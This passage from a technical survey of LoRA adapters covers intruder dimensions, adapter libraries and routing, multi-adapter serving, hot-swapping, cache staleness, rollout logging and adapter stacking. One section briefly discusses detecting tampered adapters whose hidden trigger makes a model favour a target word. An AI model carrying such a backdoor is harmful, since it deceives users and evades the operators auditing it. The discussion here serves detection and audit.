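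Dividing θ by the largest singular value of ΔW, including the scale, gives the factor by which an operator would have to strengthen the adapter to produce an intruder. If θ is 6 and the largest singular value is 4, the factor is 1.5. A factor below 1 means an intruder should already appear at normal strength.

This also explains why full fine-tuning tends not to produce intruders. It can spread a change over thousands of directions, each too weak to cross the threshold, while LoRA must put the whole change into at most r directions. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, α also made a difference. With α fixed at 8, intruders appeared at every rank tested, including very large ones.

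Xie and Alanwar checked the formula on 18 adapters for seven models. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one on 82% of layers. Guessing the same typical value for every layer of an adapter did about as well, at 83%, but that guess requires measuring the thresholds first and can't show which layers are most at risk. The formula distinguished layers that had intruders at normal update strength from layers that didn't, with an average AUC of 0.89. Intruders appeared at update strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

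#### What intruders predict

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that adapters with more intruder dimensions forgot more of what the base model could do, and that weakening those dimensions reduced forgetting without hurting performance on the new task. LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, but it forgot more when the learning rate was high and there were many intruder dimensions.

Xie and Alanwar used this to make a prediction about adapter strength. They increased the strength of 16 adapters step by step and recorded the strength at which perplexity on Wikipedia text reached 1.5 times the base model's. The rank correlation between that strength and the adapter's median measured threshold for intruders was 0.86. That strength was typically about 1.4 times the threshold, so intruders appeared before perplexity had risen that far.

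The models differed greatly in how close they were to the threshold. In a rank-256 adapter for Mistral-7B, 91% of layers had intruders at normal strength, and doubling the strength raised perplexity from 9.7 to 9,092. A rank-16 adapter for OLMo-2-7B had no intruders, and perplexity rose only from 6.0 to 7.5 even at four times the normal strength.

Two further experiments suggest that the intruders cause the forgetting. When updates had equal Frobenius norm, layers above the predicted threshold produced up to 240 times as much forgetting as layers below it. A rule that limits each layer's update according to its threshold cut forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model, without reducing performance on the new task.

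A reviewer can therefore use the thresholds to choose a safe maximum for α before deployment. This requires one singular value decomposition of each base matrix, which the reviewer can reuse for every later adapter on the same model. The evidence concerns general language ability, measured on Wikipedia text, so a low intruder count does not show that the model has kept a specific skill or still refuses harmful requests.

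### Putting a weight difference into words

These measurements are all numbers, but a reviewer usually wants a description of the adapter's effect, such as "this adapter makes the model recommend one brand". Attempts to generate such descriptions from the weights are at an early stage.

A reviewer can see which words a singular direction of ΔW favours by comparing it with the vector that the model's output layer holds for each word. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this for the strongest direction in one matrix of their Llama adapters and searched the top 20 words for the one that the trigger was meant to produce. In the most heavily tampered adapters, it appeared at position 4.75 on average. In the most lightly tampered ones, it was usually missing from the list, as it was in the benign adapters. The method therefore works best on heavily tampered adapters, and the researchers had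 the advantage of knowing which word to look for.

Such readings are also likely to be incomplete. Paul found that the goal of training was visible in both the weights and the model's activations, but the two sets of directions were almost at right angles, with a largest cosine of about 0.1. A change in one matrix passes through many more layers of computation before it affects the text, so the strongest direction in ΔW need not correspond to any word or idea a person would recognise.

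A model trained on many adapters and descriptions of their training might learn to describe a new adapter. *W2T* (2026) is part of this work, which infers an adapter's meaning and performance from its weights. It recommends treating such tools as "analytical aids rather than definitive judgments" about capability, intent or safety.

That caution applies especially to generated descriptions. Reviewers who compute the Frobenius norm of the same file will get the same number, but a description can be accurate about an adapter's main task and omit a hidden trigger. Developers can score a model that writes these descriptions only on adapters whose training they already know about. The detectors' failures on unfamiliar triggers and training methods suggest that a good score may not carry over to adapters from unknown sources.

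## Adapter libraries: one stored adapter per update

To keep updates separate over months of use, a developer can train a new adapter for each batch of material, freeze it and store it in an adapter library. An operator can then withdraw one update without retraining the rest. However, a person or a program has to pick the right adapter for each request.

### Who or what picks the adapter

The simplest method is for a person to name the adapter in the request. Software can also look up the adapter in a table by a task label, such as a customer's account number. Both methods are exact and easy to check afterwards, but somebody has to know in advance which update a request needs. A user who asks for the date of an earthquake, for example, does not know that the developer corrected the model's answer in March.

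A router chooses an adapter based on the content of the request. Many routers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Such a router stores embeddings for each adapter, computes one for the request, and attaches the adapter with the closest match. If no match is close enough, the base model answers without an adapter.

A router can attach the wrong adapter, attach one when none is needed, or fail to attach one that is needed. The last error is the hardest to notice, because the base model fluently gives its old answer. An operator can avoid routing by applying every adapter on every request, but the updates may then interfere with one another.

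### Revoking an edit by deleting its key

Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, built a library for small corrections to a model's knowledge. Their system, SoLA, handles each edit in four steps:

1. It trains a new rank-4 adapter on the corrected answer, while the base model and all earlier adapters stay frozen.
2. It stores a key, which is the list of numbers that represents the last token of the question inside the model. The key and the adapter never change afterwards.
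3. When a request arrives, the first edited layer measures the distance from the request's own list to every stored key.
4. If the nearest key is closer than 0.01, SoLA attaches that key's adapter in all the edited layers. Otherwise the base model runs alone.

The layers before the first edited one are frozen, so a question produces the same list no matter how many edits the developer adds. An earlier system, MELO, groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as new edits arrive. Luo and colleagues found that when the centres moved more often, MELO more often retrieved an adapter other than the one it had trained for the input, and its accuracy was lower.

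SoLA's accuracy gains over MELO were small. On a task of sorting US Supreme Court documents by topic, SoLA was right on 97% of edited documents and 95% of unedited ones, compared with 96% and 92% for MELO. When correcting false statements by GPT2-XL, SoLA did worse than MELO on text that had already been accurate, with a perplexity of 7.35 against 2.66.

To revoke an edit, the operator deletes its key. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this with five questions. The base model gave 20 February as the date of a 1905 earthquake at Tsetserleg. The edited model gave the correct date, 9 July, and after they deleted the edit's key, the answer returned to 20 February. Deleting three other edits also restored the base model's answers, while a fifth edit, whose key they kept, stayed in force. This outcome follows almost directly from the design, because the model with no adapter attached is the frozen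 base.

Five examples don't test the cases where revocation could fail. Suppose a question lies 0.002 from its own key and 0.008 from the key of a related edit. Once the operator deletes the nearer key, the related edit is the closest match within the threshold, so the system applies that edit's adapter instead of returning the base model's answer. SoLA also stores a key for each training example, so revoking an edit trained on several examples takes several deletions. Deleting the keys leaves the adapter file on disk.

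### Removing documents by retraining one adapter

An organisation may train a model on files that only certain staff can see, or on files it later loses the right to use. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2024) describes an adapter library designed for both situations. The method splits the documents by access level, splits large groups further to keep training times manageable, and trains one adapter on each partition.

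Their router converts sample documents from each partition into embeddings, compresses the embeddings to separate the partitions as clearly as possible, and models each partition as a cluster. For each request, it ranks the partitions by how well the request fits them. The software then removes any partition the user isn't allowed to see and attaches the adapter for the highest-ranked one that remains. In the paper's invented example, a cardiologist and a finance employee at a hospital ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer draws on patient records, and the finance employee's draws on payroll and supply costs. Because the access rules don't depend on the router's ranking, a routing error can make an answer worse but can't open a restricted partition.

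Fleshman and Van Durme tested this with pages from 21 websites, one partition per site. They gave each model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half (lower is better).

| | Falcon-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct adapter | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Router's top choice | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| How often the top choice was correct | 77% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
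| Router's top three, averaged | 14.4 | 1,456 | 25.8 | 43.0 |
| Best adapter when the user lacks access | 16.1 | 68.0 | 15.2 | 28.2 |
| Correct adapter, retrained without the pages | 13.4 | 25.8 | 11.9 | 15.4 |

The router picked the wrong adapter for roughly one page in four, even though the partitions were separate websites. The correct adapter was among its top three at least 93% of the time, but averaging the three gave poor results. On three of the four models, averaging the correct adapter with two others was worse than leaving it out.

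To remove a document, the operator deletes it and retrains only its partition's adapter. Training the new adapter without the document gives stronger assurance than any test of the model's answers could. This assurance covers only the adapter, because the base model may have been trained on the same public page, and any copy in another partition would remain.

Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less compute than retraining on the whole dataset. The saving depends on partition size. The largest website held about 86,000 of the roughly one million documents, so removing one of its pages would take about a twelfth of the compute of full retraining. Smaller partitions reduce the compute needed for removal, but the router then has to distinguish between more adapters.

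Fleshman and Van Durme trained Falcon-7B on news articles one month at a time. A model fine-tuned on each month in turn got steadily worse at the first month's articles, while a library with one adapter per month performed the same on them throughout. In this test they attached the first month's adapter themselves, so the result doesn't include errors from choosing the wrong adapter.

### Keeping every revision of a few specialists

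Mind Lab's *Macaron-V1* (2026), an August technical report on a family of open models for agent tasks, goes further in linking each update to its origins. The largest model combines a frozen base of 744 billion weights with four adapters, for chat, agent work, coding and building user interfaces. The library holds one adapter per kind of work, and each adapter goes through a series of revisions:

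1. The current model attempts a set of tasks using its tools, and an evaluator scores the attempts.
2. A program called MindForge selects useful attempts and turns them into training data.
3. Training updates the adapter, while the base stays frozen.
4. A second program, MinT, exports the adapter at a particular training step as an immutable revision, in the format the server loads.
5. MindForge's registry links the new version to its parent, training data, configuration and evaluation results.

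MinT also keeps a separate record that lists the compatible base version, the exported revisions and the saved training state. Because training can resume from that state, a later revision may contain everything learned in earlier ones. An operator can return to revision 5, but can't keep revision 6 while removing what revision 5 added. SoLA can remove an earlier edit and keep later ones because each edit has its own adapter.

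In Macaron-V1, the chat adapter also routes requests. It reads each user message and outputs one of four labels, and the server attaches the matching adapter. Updating the chat adapter can therefore change which specialist answers a request, even though the other three adapters' files are unchanged. After each answer, the server also has the chosen specialist generate a short summary to give the other adapters context from the conversation. In a test of 48 requests, routing and summaries took 1.5 of the 4.7 seconds per request.

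Mind Lab measured 99.1% routing accuracy on 6,448 requests from the adapters' own training data, so the figure doesn't show how the router handles unfamiliar requests. In 42 of the 57 errors, the router confused chat with agent work, the two most similar categories. An earlier router prompt reached 97.5% accuracy when tested through the full server on 480 requests split evenly among the four categories.

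Much less is known about how the design works in continued use. Mind Lab has published the weights and serving code and measured speed and memory use, but it describes the release as one snapshot and has not measured whether successive generations improve. Experience collected after deployment can be used for later training, but the weights do not update automatically while the model serves users. Mind Lab also acknowledges that its report includes neither a complete training specification for each specialist nor a standalone safety evaluation. An outside auditor can therefore see how the registry is meant to work, but can't use the report to trace a released adapter back to its data.

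### How much one adapter can hold

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, measured how many facts fit in one adapter. They trained adapters for two eight-billion-weight models on an invented phone book and on statements that contradict the models' knowledge, such as Paris being in Italy. They varied the rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of training material from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

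Higher-rank adapters stored more, but each rank had a limit beyond which recall fell sharply. Capacity grew more slowly than adapter size, and adapters of about rank 4 stored the most per parameter. This favours many small adapters over one large one. To test this, Back and colleagues split a 64,000-token phone book among eight rank-4 adapters and compared them with a single rank-32 adapter of the same total size. The eight adapters stayed accurate, while the single one could not store the whole book. The correct adapter was always attached in this test.

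Each small adapter held 8,000 tokens, or a few hundred names and numbers. AdapterSwap's adapters each covered more than 50 million tokens on average, but they had a higher rank. Their test was also easier, because a model can predict a page from a familiar website well without remembering every detail, while a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. The smaller figure is the better guide for operators who need exact facts.

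The form of the training material also matters. Back and colleagues trained adapters on the introductions of 15 recent research papers and had a judge model score the answers to questions about them out of 10. For Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained on the raw text scored 3.2, and adapters trained on 40 question-and-answer pairs per paper scored 5.9.

When each paper had its own adapter and an embedding router chose among them, the results were worse than with a single adapter trained on all fifteen papers. Merging the router's top three adapters raised the score to about that of the single adapter, provided the merging method discarded conflicting changes. However, even when every merged adapter was relevant, the score fell steadily as the number of merged adapters rose from one to five.

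Questions that draw on several parts of a long story were harder still. On one such test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.1 with a single adapter and 20.0 when the router chose one adapter per question from a library. With the story in its prompt, it scored 33.8 without an adapter and 38.8 with three merged adapters. A library therefore works better alongside the source documents than as a replacement. Back and colleagues have not yet tested a library on a continuing stream of updates, such as daily news.

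### What a growing library costs

Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. The table assumes two bytes per number and gives an illustrative update schedule for each library.

| Library | One adapter | Base model | Adapters that equal the base in size | A year of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 4 throughout Llama-3.1-8B | 21 MB | 16 GB | About 760 | One an hour: 184 GB |
| Rank 64 throughout Llama-2-7B, as in AdapterSwap | 320 MB | 13.5 GB | About 42 | One a week: 17 GB |
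| One specialist in the largest Macaron-V1 | 15.4 GB | 1.5 TB | About 97 | All four every week: 3.2 TB |

Fleshman and Van Durme put the weights to retrain at less than 0.1% of the base model, but a rank-64 adapter throughout Llama-2-7B comes to about 2.4%. Adapters still need little storage in total, whereas saving the whole Macaron-V1 base for each of those 208 weekly revisions would take about 310 terabytes. Adapters seem large only when compared with text. The 8,000 tokens that fit in a rank-4 adapter take up about 30 kilobytes as plain text, roughly 1/700 of the adapter's size.

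Software can index far more adapters than most operators will have. Mind Lab reports building a catalogue of a million rank-1 adapters without errors and reading back a sample of 256. The entries were not a million separately trained updates, so the test shows that the storage scales, but not that a router could choose among that many adapters. An operator can shrink a library by merging old adapters into the base model, but they can then no longer be separated.

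Near-duplicate updates are a harder problem. If a company changes a price in March and again in June, and trains an adapter each time, both keys will lie close to any question about the price. A router like SoLA's picks the nearest key, which may belong to the March adapter. The library needs a rule that a newer update replaces an older one on the same subject. It also needs a rule for withdrawals, because removing the June adapter could bring back the March price when the operator wanted neither.

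Reviewing the adapters takes more work as their number grows, even if each one is small. At one update an hour, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean adapters would raise about 88 false alarms a year. Adding an adapter leaves the weights of the others unchanged, so their earlier tests still apply to the requests they receive. But the router may send the new adapter requests that the others used to handle, so the operator has to retest the router after every addition.

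The testing load grows much faster if the router can combine adapters. With up to three adapters per request, 21 adapters give 1,561 possible combinations and 100 adapters give 166,750. No operator could test them all. Attaching at most one adapter per request keeps the number of tuned models equal to the number of adapters.

### What an auditor gains, and what the operator has to keep

A library gives an auditor a dated list of updates. If a model starts recommending a dangerous drug dose, the auditor can look up which adapter was in use, when it entered service, and what data it was trained on, then repeat the question with the adapter detached. If the developer had instead fine-tuned the model in place several times, the auditor could at best compare copies saved before and after each round.

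The list is useful only if the operator also keeps:

- each adapter file and its hash, with the exact base model it was trained on;
- the training data, the test results, and the reason for the update;
- adapters that have left service, with the dates they entered and left it;
- a log of which adapter, if any, answered each request;
- the router as it stood on each date.

Operators can easily forget to record the router's history. SoLA's keys never change, so operators can reconstruct its router for any day from the dates when they added or deleted each key. AdapterSwap's router has to be refitted when the library grows, which can also change its choice for old requests, so the operator has to save a copy each time. For Macaron-V1, the operator has to record the chat adapter's revision and the text of the routing prompt. Mind Lab notes that an adapter revision and its base aren't enough to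 reproduce a run, because the prompts, tools and sampling settings also affect the result.

Keeping old adapters can conflict with removing data. If a court orders a company to delete a set of documents, an archived adapter trained on them may still contain their content, so retraining only the current adapter is not enough. The company can destroy the old file and keep its hash, the dates it was in use and the reason it was removed. An auditor could then confirm that the update existed, but could no longer test what it did.

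## Hot-swapping and serving many adapters on one base model

Servers keep one copy of the base weights in GPU memory and compute the output of each request's adapter separately, which avoids the expense of loading a copy of the base model for every adapter. This adds little computation per token, but an operator can easily lose track of which weights produced an answer.

### One base model for a mixed batch

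A server generates text in two stages. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and during decode it produces one token of the answer with each pass through the model. A single request uses little of a GPU's capacity during decode, so servers process many requests in a batch. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found in *Punica* that increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened a decode step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, and from 17 to 34 for longer ones.

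A server can batch requests together only where they use the same weights. If an operator merges each adapter into its own copy of the model, requests for different adapters share no weights. If the adapters stay separate, every request needs the same multiplication by W₀, so the server can do it for all of them at once and then add each request's own adapter output. The table extends the small example from the first section, where W₀ returns its input unchanged. All three requests have the input (1, 1, 1).

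| Request | Adapter | Base path | Adapter path | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (1, 1, 1) | – | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | B = (1, 2, 0), A = (2, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (3, 6, 0) | (4, 7, 1) |
| 3 | B = (0, 0, 1), A = (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 2) | (1, 1, 3) |

The adapter computations are harder to batch than the base model's, because each request may need different matrices, stored in different places. Running the adapters one after another leaves most of the GPU idle, and copying their matrices into one block first takes time. Punica's GPU routine groups the requests that share an adapter and reads each adapter from its existing location in memory. At rank 16, the routine took about 42 microseconds for one request and 75 microseconds for 64 requests with 64 different adapters.

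Chen and colleagues report that Punica had 12 times the throughput of other serving systems and added about 2 milliseconds per token. The other systems could not mix adapters in a batch, so they mostly ran batches of one to three requests while Punica ran 32. Comparing Punica with vLLM running the base model alone is a better measure of how much adapters slow serving. On a seven-billion-weight model, vLLM produced 1,140 tokens per second without adapters and Punica produced 1,044 with them, about 8% fewer.

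### Moving adapters between main memory and the GPU

A GPU's memory also limits how many adapters a server can offer if all of them stay on the GPU. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) kept all adapters in main memory and copied only those that the current batch needed to the GPU. A rank-8 adapter for the four attention matrices in each layer of Llama-7B takes about 17 megabytes, so 2,000 of them take about 34 gigabytes, which is a large part of an 80-gigabyte GPU's memory but a modest amount of main memory.

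S-LoRA divides free GPU memory into small, equal pages and uses them for both adapters and the stored data of running requests. In each matrix, a rank-16 adapter takes as many pages as 16 tokens of text. The server can therefore reuse the space one adapter leaves behind for an adapter of a different rank or for a longer conversation. It also fetches the adapters of waiting requests early. Punica skips this step because copying an adapter to the GPU takes about 2 milliseconds and a decode step takes about 30, so the copy finishes while other requests are still running.

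Sheng and colleagues compared S-LoRA with two alternatives on Llama-7B, using rank-8 adapters and one 80-gigabyte GPU. The figures are requests per second.

| Adapters | S-LoRA | Separate merged copies | Hugging Face's library, one adapter per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

Throughput fell only about 5% as the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000, because a batch holds a limited number of requests and so uses a limited number of adapters. The requests were synthetic, and most went to a few popular adapters. A test based on real traffic to a chatbot website had only about 26 adapters. Merging an adapter into the base model was faster when the server had only one, but slower when it had more than two, because the server had to keep adding and subtracting weights to switch between them.

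Current servers work in much the same way. vLLM has separate limits for the number of adapters in a batch, the number in main memory and the highest rank. It advises operators to set the rank limit no higher than the rank of their largest adapter, because a limit of 256 for rank-64 adapters wastes memory. vLLM's *model manager* still uses components named after Punica. SGLang removes the least recently used adapter when its GPU space for adapters is full. KServe is a platform for running models, and its guide *LoRA Adapters for LLMInferenceService* estimates that switching adapters for a request takes 1 to 5 milliseconds and that each adapter uses 50 to 500 megabytes of GPU memory.

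### Why mixture-of-experts models push operators to merge

The adapter path can be much slower on a mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of such a model contain many sub-networks, called experts, and the model picks a few of them for each token. Hugging Face warns that its library computes the adapter's contribution for every expert, including those the token does not use. This wastes little during training, since a long text uses most experts at least once. During decode, only one new token per request passes through the layer, so if the layer has 128 experts and the token uses 8, the other 120 computations are wasted.

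Hugging Face therefore recommends merging the adapter into the base model, which removes the extra work but means the two are no longer separate. Its library can't run a mixed batch while an adapter is merged, so an operator who wants to offer four merged updates at the same time needs four copies of the base.

This waste is specific to the library's method, since a server could multiply only by the A and B of the experts it uses. vLLM has supported adapters on these layers since version 0.11.2, so operators can measure its speed before they decide whether to merge. Some adapters store a separate pair of matrices for each expert, and others stack them into one block. When a vLLM server accepts both layouts, the operator has to declare which one each adapter uses. If the declaration is wrong, the adapter loads without an error but the model produces nonsense.

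### Replacing an adapter in place

Loading a second adapter beside the first takes extra memory. A hot-swap writes the new adapter over the old one instead. Hugging Face's *Hotswapping adapters* describes the procedure for its PEFT library:

1. The program loads the base model and a first adapter, which gets the name "default".
2. It calls the function `hotswap_adapter` with the location of a second adapter and the name "default".
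3. The function reads the second adapter's settings and matrices and checks that they fit the layers the first one used.
4. It replaces the first adapter's A, B and scale with the new ones. The base weights stay where they are.
5. The next request runs on the second adapter, which still has the name "default".

The swap also helps with compiled models. PyTorch can compile a model into faster code, but it may have to recompile if the matrix shapes change. To avoid this, the program must choose a maximum rank and reserve space for it before loading the first adapter, then pad every adapter to that rank with zeros. A rank-8 adapter in a rank-16 slot has eight extra rows of zeros in A and eight extra columns of zeros in B, which leave the product BA unchanged. The scale must still use the original rank of 8. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the default maximum is 128, at which a rank-8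 adapter takes up 16 times the memory it needs.

Hot-swapping works only for LoRA, and the new adapter must change the same layers as the old one or a subset of them. Hugging Face advises first loading the adapter that covers the most layers. If the new adapter covers fewer layers, the swap must disable the old matrices in the remaining layers, or part of the old update will stay active. An operator can check this by comparing A and B in the running model with the matrices in the new adapter file.

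Because the name stays the same, you can't tell from a log that records "default" for every request which weights produced each answer. vLLM has a similar option, `load_inplace`, which replaces an adapter's weights under its existing name. It suits reinforcement learning, where training continually produces new weights and the server loads them without interrupting requests in progress. An answer being generated during the swap may then come partly from each version, and neither version alone would reproduce it.

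### Cached text and stale answers

To produce each new token, a model needs information about all the earlier ones. Its attention layers compute two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

Keys and values depend on the adapter. If the matrix in the earlier example computes keys, the same token has the key (1, 1, 1) under the base model, (4, 7, 1) under the first adapter and (1, 1, 3) under the second. Even an adapter that doesn't modify the key and value matrices changes the keys and values of later layers, because it changes the input to those layers.

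Servers also reuse the cache between requests. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, and the server can skip prefill for any opening it has already processed. To recognise a match, vLLM divides the text into blocks of tokens and hashes each block's tokens together with the previous block's hash and anything else that affects the result, including the adapter's ID (*Automatic Prefix Caching*). Requests with identical text but different adapters therefore don't share blocks.

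This protection fails if the ID stays the same while the weights change. Suppose a server has cached 2,000 tokens of instructions under version 1 of an adapter, and the operator then loads version 2 in place. The next request has the same opening text and the same ID, so its hashes match. Unless the swap also clears the cache, the server reuses version 1's keys and values for the instructions and runs version 2 only on the user's question, so the answer comes from an untested mixture of the two versions. If the operator swapped versions to remove a harmful update, that update continues to influence answers through the cache. vLLM discards the least recently used blocks first, so the most common openings would stay in the cache longest.

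vLLM requires each adapter to have a unique ID but does not enforce this. By default, it loads an adapter only if that adapter isn't already loaded, so if two adapters share an ID, a request for the second can run on the first. vLLM's sample code for fetching adapters from cloud storage computes the ID from the adapter's name, so new weights under an old name would get the old ID.

The simplest remedy is never to reuse a name or ID. vLLM also lets a request include a salt, an extra value that goes into the hash of the first block. This is mainly meant to stop one customer from detecting another's cached text by timing the answers. An operator could include the adapter file's hash in the salt, so a new version never matches an old version's blocks.

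Some deployments run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, and pass the key-value cache between them. During an update, llm-d, a project for running language models on clusters, requires the same version on both machines that handle a request. Otherwise the decode machine would continue from keys and values that a different version had computed.

### Activated LoRA

An ordinary adapter can't use the base model's cache, so even a small job can take a lot of computation. For example, the base model might answer a question at the end of a 10,000-token conversation, and an adapter might then check the answer for invented facts. The server would have to process all 10,000 tokens again with the adapter's weights.

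Activated LoRA, which applies the adapter only from a chosen sequence of tokens onwards, avoids this. The server reuses the base model's cache for the text before this invocation sequence and processes only the rest. Hugging Face says this can make such tasks at least ten times faster. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model* (2025) presents a modified vLLM that shares cached text between the base model and its activated adapters.

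The adapter and the base model can share the cache only for text before the invocation sequence. The adapter's keys and values would corrupt a later answer from the base model, so the program has to keep a clean copy of the cache from before the adapter started. Activated adapters often need a higher rank than ordinary ones, because they act on fewer tokens. They must stay separate from the base weights, since a merged ΔW would apply to every token.

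The invocation sequence can also fail to match. Suppose it consists of the tokens "b" and "c", and the prompt contains "abc". If the tokenizer has a single token for "ab", it splits the text into "ab" and "c", and the sequence never appears. The base model then answers without the adapter, even though the request named it. Hugging Face recommends starting and ending the sequence with special tokens, which never combine with their neighbours.

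### Moving traffic from one version to the next

An operator can avoid most of the problems of an in-place swap by loading the new version under its own name and moving requests to it gradually. Gateway API Inference Extension's *LoRA Adapter Rollout* shows how to do this on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines. Clients always ask for "food-review", and a rule at the gateway turns that into a particular version:

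1. The rule sends every request to food-review-v1.
2. The operator loads food-review-v2 and changes the rule to send it 10% of requests.
3. If the new version does well, the operator raises its share to 50% and then to 100%.
4. The operator unloads food-review-v1.

Until the last step, rolling back only requires changing the rule. In the guide's test of the 90/10 rule, 3 of 20 requests went to the new version. Real rollouts need far more requests to reveal rare faults. If version 2 gave a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 requests on average and received 500 requests a day, the chance of seeing none on the first day would be 61%. The rule splits requests, not users, so consecutive messages in one conversation can go to different versions.

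Each response includes the name of the version that answered, which is more useful than the name the client asked for but doesn't confirm which adapter files were used. In the guide's sample settings, food-review-v1 and food-review-v2 both point to the same files. That is harmless in a demonstration, but in real use the log would show a version change even though the adapter had stayed the same.

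Changing the rule is not enough to withdraw a version. llm-d's *LoRA Adapter Rollout*, a later version of the guide, has vLLM load adapters from a folder whenever a request names one. An operator who withdraws a harmful adapter has to both delete its folder and unload it from GPU memory. Deleting the folder prevents vLLM from loading the adapter again, but a copy may stay in GPU memory. If the operator only unloads that copy, the next request that names the adapter will load it again. This setup also relies on vLLM's option to load adapters while it runs, which vLLM advises against in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment.

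### What the request log has to record

An auditor investigating a bad answer has to know exactly what ran, and neither the adapter's name nor the name in the request is enough. The Gateway API Inference Extension documentation shows a gateway rule that sends any unrecognised name to a default model. With such a rule, a client who misspells an adapter's name gets a fluent answer from the base model. vLLM can also apply an adapter that the request didn't name. Some speech models come with an audio adapter, and the operator can set vLLM to apply it whenever a request contains a recording.

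| Field | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Time, server and request number | Which adapters were loaded when the request ran |
| Name requested and name served | Whether the gateway changed the request |
| Hash of the adapter folder, or "none" | Which weights answered, even if somebody reused the name |
| Hash and loading precision of the base model | What the adapter was attached to |
| Server software version and adapter settings | Whether the server applied the whole adapter |
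| Number of tokens from the cache, and the salt | Whether old keys and values could have affected the answer |
| Starting point of an activated adapter | Whether the adapter ran at all |
| Prompt, sampling settings and answer | What to run again, and what to compare it with |

vLLM has an option that saves time by applying adapters only to certain kinds of matrix. With this option on, the server can run only part of an adapter while the log gives the hash of the whole file, so the server settings are also needed to tell what ran.

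vLLM's list of loaded models gives each adapter's storage location and can also give the name of its base model. The operator supplies both, and neither proves what the files contained. A more reliable method is for the program that loads an adapter to hash the folder first and put the start of the hash in the name, for example "support-3fa91c". The name then appears in every response, and clients can go on asking for "support". A request log also needs a second log beside it, with the time and hash of every load, swap and unload, so that an auditor can find the answers that were in progress when the weights changed.

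## Stacking adapters and removing one of them

Stacking means applying several adapters to the same request, for instance when a task needs several skills at once. *LoRA Soups*, by Prabhakar, Li and colleagues, combines adapters that each teach one skill, for example to solve hard mathematical word problems by writing code. This helps when examples of the combined task are hard to find. An operator who later removes one adapter can easily work out which weights remain, but will find it much harder to predict how the model will behave.

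### Weight differences add exactly

With two adapters attached, a layer computes

h = W₀x + ΔW₁x + ΔW₂x

The two adapters from the serving example are B₁ = (1, 2, 0) with A₁ = (2, 0, 1), and B₂ = (0, 0, 1) with A₂ = (1, 1, 0). For the input (1, 1, 1), the base path gives (1, 1, 1) and the adapters add (3, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 2), so the output is (4, 7, 3). The order of the adapters makes no difference. If the server skips ΔW₁, the output is (1, 1, 3), the same as if only ΔW₂ had been added to the base model.

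A single adapter can represent the pair. Once each adapter's scale has been multiplied into its own B, placing B₁ beside B₂ and A₁ above A₂, as in the PiSSA conversion, gives factors whose product is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. This product has rank at most r₁ + r₂. In the example, its rows are (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0), and its rank is 2. Anyone who knows that the first r₁ columns of the combined B came from the first adapter can separate the two again, but that boundary is not stored in the matrices.

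Some methods apply each adapter at a share of the total instead of at full strength. *Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025) uses adapters as security patches for image models that recognise traffic signs, and one of its formulas has shares that sum to 1. If four patches have a quarter each and the operator removes one, resetting the remaining shares to a third makes each remaining patch a third stronger. The operator has to keep the old shares to leave those patches unchanged.

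### Effects do not add

The sums are exact only within a layer, because the next layer multiplies its input by its own weights. Suppose a model has two layers with one weight each, 2 and 3. If one adapter adds a to the first weight and another adds b to the second, an input of 1 gives an output of (2 + a)(3 + b).

| Adapters attached | Calculation | Output | Change from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
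| None | 2 × 3 | 6 | – |
| a = 1 | 3 × 3 | 9 | +3 |
| b = 1 | 2 × 4 | 8 | +2 |
| Both | 3 × 4 | 12 | +6 |

The separate effects sum to 5, but the joint effect is 6. The formula multiplies out to 6 + 3a + 2b + ab, and the extra 1 comes from the term ab, which is nonzero only when both adapters are attached. For the same reason, removing a from the pair lowers the output by 4, from 12 to 8, although adding a on its own raised it by only 3. A real model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so it has many such interaction terms, which can be positive or negative.

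Adapters that pass their tests alone can fail when combined. Zhou and Zhang (2026) warn in *SCALE-LoRA* that combining relevant adapters does not guarantee reliable outputs.

### Four public adapters in one model

Aharon and colleagues measured the effect of combining adapters in a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop. They began with six public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and checked, as described earlier, whether each had the right base and a non-negligible update, defined here as one with a Frobenius norm above 1.0, scale included.

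Two adapters failed. One, advertised for writing code, had a norm of 0.02 and left the model's behaviour almost unchanged, although its file was 160 megabytes. The other, the Llama 3 adapter described earlier, had a norm of about 46. Its settings file correctly listed Llama 3 as the base model, but its download page listed Llama 3.1. The four that passed covered mathematics (norm 16.6), code (1.7), medicine (1.6) and general language tasks (1.1).

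The researchers then added all four updates to the base weights and tested the merged model on GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). An unmerged stack at the same strength would compute the same function, apart from rounding.

| | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| All four at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
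| All four at half strength | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |

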